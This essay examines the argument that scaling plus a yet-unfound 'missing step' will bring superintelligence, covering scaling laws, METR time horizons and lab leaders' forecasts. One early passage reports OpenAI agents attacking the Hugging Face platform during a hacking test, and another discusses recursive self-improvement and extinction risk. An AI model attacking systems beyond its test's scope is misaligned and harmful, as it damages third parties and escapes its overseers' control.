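# The "scale up, then find the missing step" argument for superintelligence

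## The argument and the dispute over it

Leaders of frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) often argue that superintelligence is within reach. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that more computing power will take present methods most of the way, and that either human researchers or the AI itself will find whatever is still missing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Critics answer that nobody has explained how researchers or AI would find what is missing.

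The two sides clashed directly in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's development work its model, Claude, now does, and concluded that the trend, if it continues far enough, points to AI that designs its own successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. Anthropic added that RSI was "not inevitable".

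On September 8, an Anthropic engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The dispute bears on catastrophic risk because nobody has worked out the last step toward the system the labs are trying to build, including how to make it safe. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026), reports that Amodei concedes researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

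### Newport's reply

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, answered the Anthropic staff twice in two days. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he wrote in the second and clearer essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that superintelligence may not be possible, and that if it is, it is many technical innovations away. In his view, scaling up large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, would not come close. He calls the idea that the models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves "a rhetorical crutch", a way to discuss science-fiction scenarios without addressing the technical details.

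Newport still worries about the labs, and expects the harm to be "cyber mayhem". The main example is an incident from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents, programs that let a language model take actions in a loop, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking test. The day before, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) had narrowed the danger to agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and no human supervision, and are left running for days. Newport thinks the labs could stop work on these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", but the essay gives no figures to support this.

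Sources connected to the AI companies have persuaded Newport that belief in a futurist vision explains much of the companies' reckless behavior. On this account, people at the labs think humanity's fate depends on who builds superintelligence first. This accusation differs from fraud and is in some ways more worrying, since a company that only wanted money would presumably drop a dangerous project that earned none. Newport grants that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may also have added pressure to do well on the hacking test.

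Newport had asked the "how" question a year earlier in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference lecturing for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects a cloned Tyrannosaurus, and would laugh if the speaker offered only extrapolation and a general sense that genetics is moving fast. The comparison is good, but a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models found a flaw in it. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal, and even the sceptics among them expected success in fifteen years instead of five, talks about fences would be sensible. The same researcher pointed out that human brains already do things far beyond language models, so some algorithm for doing them exists, regardless of who finds it or when.

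Newport's position also has a weakness. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence, nobody knows how far away it is either. "Many, many key technical innovations" is a forecast, and Newport, like the labs, doesn't say how many. The 2025 essay relied on the claim that the best coding models struggled with anything beyond basic demonstrations. That claim about the remaining distance could be checked, and it has not held up well.

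### The argument in four premises

With the personalities taken out, the labs' argument comes to this:

1. Scaling has brought steady gains.
2. The gains will continue.
3. Something may still be missing.
4. Researchers, or the AI itself, will find it in time.

Therefore, superintelligence is coming.

Scaling means improving AI by using more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), more data and larger models, instead of changing the basic method. The best-known support for premise 1 comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute, data and size. The missing step in premise 3 is whatever still separates scaled-up versions of current methods from superintelligence, whether or not anyone can name it.

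Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually treated as a milestone between present AI and superintelligence. The term ordinarily means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, but definitions vary a great deal. *The AGI Mythology* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. A very useful office product could meet that definition without matching a good scientist at anything. For superintelligence, the label matters less than what the system can do, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests that the relevant test is whether the system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself.

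Premises 1 and 2 can both be true and still not deliver the conclusion, because premise 3 concedes that the gains may run out short of the goal. Premise 4 has to close the gap. A little arithmetic makes its weight visible. Let *g* be the probability that the gains continue, *m* the probability that something is missing even so, and *f* the probability that someone finds it in time. If continued gains are enough whenever nothing is missing, then:

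P(superintelligence) = *g* × [(1 − *m*) + *m* × *f*]

If, for illustration, *g* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.8, the answer is about 83% when *f* is 0.9 and about 25% when *f* is 0.1. Two people can therefore agree about scaling and about the likelihood of a gap, and still end up that far apart. Their answers will be much closer only if they think that probably nothing is missing. With *m* = 0.2, the same change in *f* moves the answer only from 88% to 74%.

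Many researchers have given *m* a high value. The AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, let alone superintelligence. The survey is old for this field, and some respondents have surely changed their minds. But such doubts about scaling explain why lab leaders include premise 3.

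Premise 4 also usually has weak support. Premise 1 is backed by years of measurements, and premise 2 can at least be supported by extrapolating from them. For premise 4, there is often no agreement on what the missing step is. Scientific American proposes flexible reasoning that carries over from one field to another. Anthropic worries about research judgment, the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce it. Progress on one of these is not necessarily progress on the other. The words "in time" also add a deadline, which needs its own evidence. If the step took forty years to find, the labs' forecasts would be wrong even if superintelligence eventually arrived.

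The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does offer a reason to believe the premise, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarizes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, since both reward persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from neighboring fields, and both offer answers that a machine can check. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years, so he expects a similar jump in AI research. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that AI research is checkable in the way mathematics is.

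### What AI can do in December 2026

Anyone who last looked at these systems a year or two ago will underrate premise 1. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran four separate machine checks and got no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For longer practical work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task,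 in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It now reaches up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers and doubles about every 3.6 months. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because training by trial and error works best where a computer can mark the answer, and nobody has an automatic marker for a good research direction. If something is missing, judgment is a sensible place to look for it.

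### Three charges that get run together

Critics tend to claim together that the argument is false, that nobody can test it, and that the labs make it for money. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

Some critics say the argument's premises are false. Writing in Fortune (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated a complaint first made in 2022 about "serious holes in the scaling argument", which is directed at premise 2. More recent critics mostly dispute premise 4. In September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart of AI's growing share of research work. Narayanan listed what people overlook: handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and none of this guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. Narayanan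 expects people to remain the bottleneck, doing the in-between work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the step from automated AI research to superintelligence in general. Models get good at what they can practice, Reed argues, and for most jobs the practice material doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but holds few records of the steps involved in doing it. A data center can't simulate the missing experience either, because much of it depends on how customers and rivals react, which nobody knows in advance. An AI improving itself in isolation would therefore get better at its own tests while learning little about anything else. Reed still thinks superintelligence is possible, but disputes the "in time" part of the argument. If the essay is right, the missing ingredient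 comes from years of slow deployment in the real economy. The obvious reply is that AI researchers might devise a method that learns new jobs very quickly from little experience. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without real problems to try it on, which seems plausible but is also a guess.

The charge that the claim is untestable concerns its wording. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "AI will do X by 2028" is falsifiable if X is clear, but "We will find the missing step" is not, because however many years pass without the step, it could still be found the next year. The AI Now Institute complains that vague definitions and dates make the case for AGI hard to contest. But someone else can repair a vague statement by making it precise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad does this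 for the self-improvement claim before attacking it. He requires a quantity that grows, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that the acceleration produces a break in human history.

The same claim cannot be both untestable and refuted by evidence. Yet *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that evidence from 2023 to 2025 refutes the mechanism of runaway self-improvement, and also sets superintelligence risk apart from risks that meet the standard of falsifiability. The two charges are compatible if the dated versions of the claim are false and the undated ones are untestable, but then the critic has to say which version is being criticized. Some of the paper's evidence is also weak. It cites shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, as a sign of diminishing returns, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached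 that limit.

The charge about money concerns the labs' motives. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers saw the lab leaders' claims as "marketing spin" that helped justify enormous spending. Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion energy, recognized the pattern from that field, where utopia is always "just one round of investment away". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether Anthropic's June report was more "marketing hype and bluster", even though the report also said the world should have the option to pause AI development. El Louadi and AI Now Institute combine this charge with the others. Even if the charge is true, it doesn't refute any of the four premises, because people raise money for things that work as well as for things that don't. A financial motive does justify less trust in a lab's unsupported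 claims, and premise 4 often rests on little more than such claims.

Many people who doubt the argument reject the charge about money, at least in its crude form. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical about imminent superintelligence but dismisses comparisons with Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold a technology that did not work. The labs' technology verifiably works, and many people outside the companies share their expectations. A Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) also gives some support to Newport's reading. It described how Amodei's essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks have built a "constellation of beliefs" among the staff. Conviction and commercial interest can coexist in a company, and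 at Anthropic, which went public in the fall of 2026, they would be hard to tell apart from outside.

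## What scaling predicts and where the prediction stops

Premises 1 and 2, that scaling has brought steady gains and that the gains will continue, are the best-supported part of the labs' argument. Most of the support comes from two curves. One shows how a model's error at predicting text changes with compute, and the other shows how the length of tasks that models can finish changes over time. Both have held up well, but neither measures superintelligence.

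### Where the confidence came from

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson" about a pattern he saw repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helped for a while, but then a simpler method that made better use of growing computing power overtook it. In chess, brute-force search beat programs that tried to imitate human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in speech recognition, computer vision and, twenty years after chess, Go.

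Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about which AI methods work best. It doesn't forecast how far any of them will go or mention large language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that such models were the right route at all, because they learn by imitating what people wrote rather than from the results of their own actions. People who cite the essay as an argument for bigger chatbots are going well beyond what he has argued.

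Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, did make the stronger claim. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. When a columnist wrote that this brought the company no closer to human-level AI, de Freitas replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the same post, he listed what remained to be done, including safer and more efficient models, smarter memory and new kinds of data, and said that solving these problems would deliver AGI. Memory is a research problem that more chips alone won't solve, so even his case for scaling included missing steps.

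### What a scaling law predicts

A language model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2.30 if *p* is 10%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and zero if it is 100%. The average penalty over a large body of text is called the loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

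In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Dario Amodei among them, trained language models of many sizes and plotted the loss of each. The points fell close to a power law:

L = aC^(−k)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, a is a constant that depends on the units, and k sets how fast the loss falls. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −k. Kaplan and colleagues put k at about 0.05 for compute spent efficiently. With that value:

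- Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%.
- A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, a cut of about 21%.
- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

This meant the labs could train a few small, cheap models, draw the line, and predict the loss of a huge model before paying to train it. But each further 11% cut in loss requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

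Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that labs following the earlier work had been splitting their compute badly, building models that were too large and giving them too little text. Their formula, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), treats size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the minimum error, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. To test the formula, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on almost every test, scoring about 67% on the MMLU exam against Gopher's 60%. This supports premise 2, because better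 use of the same compute also brings progress. It also shows that a scaling "law" is a curve fitted to experiments, and that new experiments can change the training recipe.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor, E, at 1.69. With their other fitted values, Chinchilla's loss comes to about 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on infinite text would reach 1.69, which is only 13% lower, so on this fit no amount of scaling could halve the loss. The typical probability given to the correct next token would rise from about 1 in 7 for Chinchilla to about 1 in 5.4 for the infinite model.

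AI has since gone from middling exam scores to finishing some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, even though the loss seemed to have very little room to improve. Either tiny changes in loss bring enormous changes in ability, or much of the ability came from something other than lower loss, and probably both are true. Forecasting the loss is therefore not enough to forecast what the model can do.

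### From loss to ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called the abilities that appeared this way emergent. If such jumps are common, forecasters can't use small models' results to predict what larger ones will do. Some people still found this encouraging, because whatever is missing might appear in the next larger model.

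*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden leap even though the model improved gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the score rose smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, and they produced apparent emergent abilities in image models by deliberately choosing harsh scoring rules.

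This is a good result, but it helps forecasters less than it might seem to. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the harsh score is often the one that matters. The effect is extreme for long jobs. If a project takes a thousand steps and every one must be right, a model that is 99% reliable at each step will almost never finish, one at 99.9% will finish about 37% of the time, and one at 99.99% about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, which improves these odds. Still, a forecaster who could perfectly predict reliability per step would also need to know how many steps the job has and how many mistakes can be made without ruining it, and nobody knows either for "do original AI research".

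Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. They mainly studied how often performance improves predictably as loss falls. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, including reading comprehension, common-sense questions and law school admission tests, and plotted models' scores against their loss. A task counted as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. Of the rest, nine showed no trend, seven were too noisy, six went up and down, four got worse as loss fell, and two stayed flat and then rose sharply.

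The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, two collections of training text looked equally good when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web pages, but one looked much better when they measured it on computer code. On another test, the same switch changed which collection looked better. They also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and three scaled differently in the two teams' setups. One of those three is weak evidence, because one team's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

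Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, objected that the 39% rests on judging graphs by eye. Lourie and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "close to a straight line". Robertson gave the same 46 graphs to OpenAI's o3 model with differently worded instructions. A very strict wording produced 3 predictable tasks, while wordings nearer to the paper's own definition produced between 23 and 30. The objection is fair, and 39% shouldn't be quoted as an exact figure. But o3 isn't much more consistent, since it counted 24 predictable tasks on one run and 30 on another with the same instructions. It also counted as predictable both tasks on which performance stayed flat and then rose sharply, a rise that a forecaster with only small models would miss.

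No version of the instructions produced predictable improvement on the nine tasks that showed no trend or the four where performance got worse. So on the most generous count about a third of the tasks were unpredictable, and on every count more than a quarter were. Robertson accepts the paper's other findings.

A more serious limit is the size of the models. One of the two sets stopped at a billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and small models may show no trend on a law exam simply because they are all guessing. Gadre and colleagues also made a more modest claim, that the average score over many tasks is predictable, and an average can be predictable even when the individual scores are not. A predictable average supports premise 2. It helps less with the missing step, which may be one particular ability, such as research judgment, because the average doesn't show when that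 ability will arrive.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of loss by measuring finished work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

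ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, p is one half, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β).

The number describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

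METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 270 hours after a year at the faster rate, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 90 hours at the older rate, or a little over two working weeks.

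The time horizon trend is a better forecast than most in this field because it could soon be proved wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, proposes that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. If METR's trend continues, the 50% horizon will pass two working weeks around the middle of 2027. The trend will have broken if the horizon is still near 27 hours by then.

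The reported growth rate held up when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would move the date of any milestone by only about four months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

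Increasing the horizon by the same factor can take different amounts of progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting difficulty rise with task length in whatever way best fit the data. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and the best models passed that easy stretch long ago. But nobody knows whether there is another easy stretch or a very hard one among tasks that take several months, because METR has no tasks that long.

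The data also could not reveal a ceiling until models had started to approach it. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data far better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-curve, which rises and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. Not fitting an S-curve was sensible, because its early part looks just like an exponential and small changes in the data would put the ceiling almost anywhere.

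METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. The human times come from people new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, but someone who knows the project may need much less time. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

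Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization that employs Hong. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its own AI capability index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims a far larger gap. Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the conversion gave a horizon of nearly 27 hours for the best models of September 2026. The companies' figures work out to around 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

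The true gap is probably much smaller than the hundredfold or more in this comparison. Naam estimated the 27 hours from an index, at a stricter success rate than METR's headline figure, and METR did not measure it. Staff may also ask AI for things that nobody could do, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with Hong's results and with METR's own tests on messy work. Anyone using the time horizon to predict when AI will do a researcher's job needs to estimate the gap and know whether it is shrinking.

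### What "scaling" now covers

When Kaplan and Hoffmann wrote, scaling meant training larger models on more text. Text is finite, and Hoffmann's formula requires more of it for larger models, so labs had good reason to find other uses for compute. They now put a great deal into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. They also use more compute at run time, by letting the model reason at length before it answers or by running it many times and picking the best result.

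OpenAI showed both effects when it announced its o1 model in September 2024. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high school students, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gains are real, but as with the older scaling laws, the compute required grows quickly, and it took a thousand times as many attempts to add 19 percentage points.

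The wider meaning of "scaling" strengthens premise 1, since there are now more ways to turn compute into ability, but it makes premise 2 harder to judge. The old laws describe text prediction, and their long record doesn't automatically apply to reinforcement learning, which needs answers that can be checked. Research judgment has no such answers, so a lab could greatly increase its spending on reinforcement learning and still have nothing to train research judgment on.

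Some of the recent fast growth in the time horizon may also be temporary. A lab can increase reinforcement learning fiftyfold without adding chips by raising it from 1% to 50% of its training compute. Once it has done so, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. On this view, the time horizon should return to a slower pace of growth after the shift is complete. The argument is reasonable, but METR's November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

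People also jump from "more compute makes models better" to "more compute is enough". The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore separate a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The evidence for the weak hypothesis is excellent, but De Freitas's slogan depends on the strong one.

### What researchers thought in 2025

The survey that the AI Now Institute cites came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which published the results in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics. The question concerned current approaches, so a respondent could call scaling insufficient and still expect AGI soon by another route. It is also unclear how many would count today's reinforcement learning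 as one of the "current approaches" of early 2025 and how many as a new one.

Nobody appears to have put the same question to a comparable group since. The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues collected its answers in 2023, although a journal published it in October 2025 and Sarma and colleagues described it in early 2026 as the most recent large one. It also asked a different question, which was when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labor, the median was 2116. The two questions sound alike, so the gap of 69 years suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

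The AAAI figure is therefore still the best available record of what researchers think about scaling itself, but it is 21 months old. When the respondents answered, the best models had a time horizon of less than two hours.

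## How lab leaders describe what is still missing

Several people who run AI labs, like the academics in the AAAI survey, doubt that scaling will be enough, but they disagree about what else it will take. Some leaders say nothing essential is missing. Others expect a small number of breakthroughs, and say how many but not what they are. Others name a particular ability that today's models lack, most often continual learning, which means learning from experience after training has finished. The rest want a new research programme. Several leaders have moved between these positions, sometimes within one interview.

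### Hassabis and the "one or two" breakthroughs

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Kanchwala calls this the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

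Demis Hassabis's AGI forecast shortened quickly in 2026. In January he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. In April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October his forecast was two to three years, or 2028 to 2029.

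It is unclear how much of this change came from progress on the missing parts. 澎湃新闻 gives the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company Hassabis also runs, as one reason for the shorter forecast. That progress may justify optimism about AI in science, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can learn on the job. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), a French report on the same interview, says DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

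Hassabis described those limits most fully in January. He thought AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" and that scaling up existing ideas probably wouldn't be enough. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the text a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. That is more than one or two, but a single breakthrough could supply several of them. In the spring he still thought "one or 2 things" might be missing, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

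As a partial answer, Hassabis wants to combine large language models with the kind of learning DeepMind's AlphaZero used for board games, which it learned by playing against itself. This combination has not yet been demonstrated, and he admitted that games are much easier than the real world and that nobody knows whether the method will carry over.

### Amodei and the possibility that nothing is missing

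Amodei comes closer to saying that present methods are enough. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, from February 13, 2026, he said that models already acquire broad knowledge and skills in training and learn from whatever is in their context while they work. He thought these two abilities "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure and acknowledged there might be gaps.

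Amodei's confidence comes from a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever methods matter much less than a short list of factors: compute, the amount and variety of data, training time, a goal that keeps working at large scale, and numerically stable calculations. His main example is that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to generalize. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize similarly as labs extend it from mathematics contests to many kinds of task.

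Patel objected that a human video editor gets much better over six months by learning an employer's tastes, whereas a model doesn't. Amodei replied that coding agents manage without this because they can read a whole codebase into their context. Patel answered that a codebase is a written memory of the job, and most jobs don't have one. This is a serious objection because, if he is right, the success of coding agents may not carry over to other work.

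One of Amodei's answers is a longer context, which he called an "engineering and inference problem" rather than a research problem. He thought a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. If a million tokens represents one or two weeks on the job, six months would take 13 to 26 million. Patel noted that context lengths had barely grown in two years and that users see quality fall when contexts get very long. Amodei said this may happen because models are trained on short contexts and then run on long ones. He saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but in another interview that month he doubted that it was necessary.

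Unlike most of the other lab leaders, Dario Amodei said how he might be wrong. He said models could master every task whose results a computer can check and still fall short on planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. Anthropic's later uncertainty about research judgment is an example of this problem. His hunch was that there was a roughly even chance of the "country of geniuses" arriving in one to three years. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought it "crazy to say that this won't happen by 2035".

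### Altman and Zuckerberg

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his description more than once. On January 5, 2025, he wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He didn't describe the method, and VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that he gave no timeline. The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" is also open to interpretation. TIME gives OpenAI's historical definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while VentureBeat gives it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after the post, as rumors spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

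When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that the model still lacked an important part of AGI, the ability to keep learning from what it came across in use. This doesn't strictly contradict his January post, which said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, since a company can know how to build something before it has built it. But he didn't say how OpenAI would close this gap.

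By the end of the year, Altman had a third position. Kantrowitz paraphrased him as wishing everybody could agree that AGI had already "whooshed by" and that the industry was moving on to superintelligence. Asked about this, Hassabis said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. In February 2026, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

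Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said something similar in an open letter in July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He did not name any missing ability. At the time, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was telling interviewers that scaling up language models would never produce human-level AI.

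### Sutskever, LeCun and the return to research

Ilya Sutskever makes the fullest case for a new research programme. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was back to research, "just with big computers".

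Sutskever thinks the problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He thinks this explains why they can do brilliantly on hard tests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one and later bring back the original bug.

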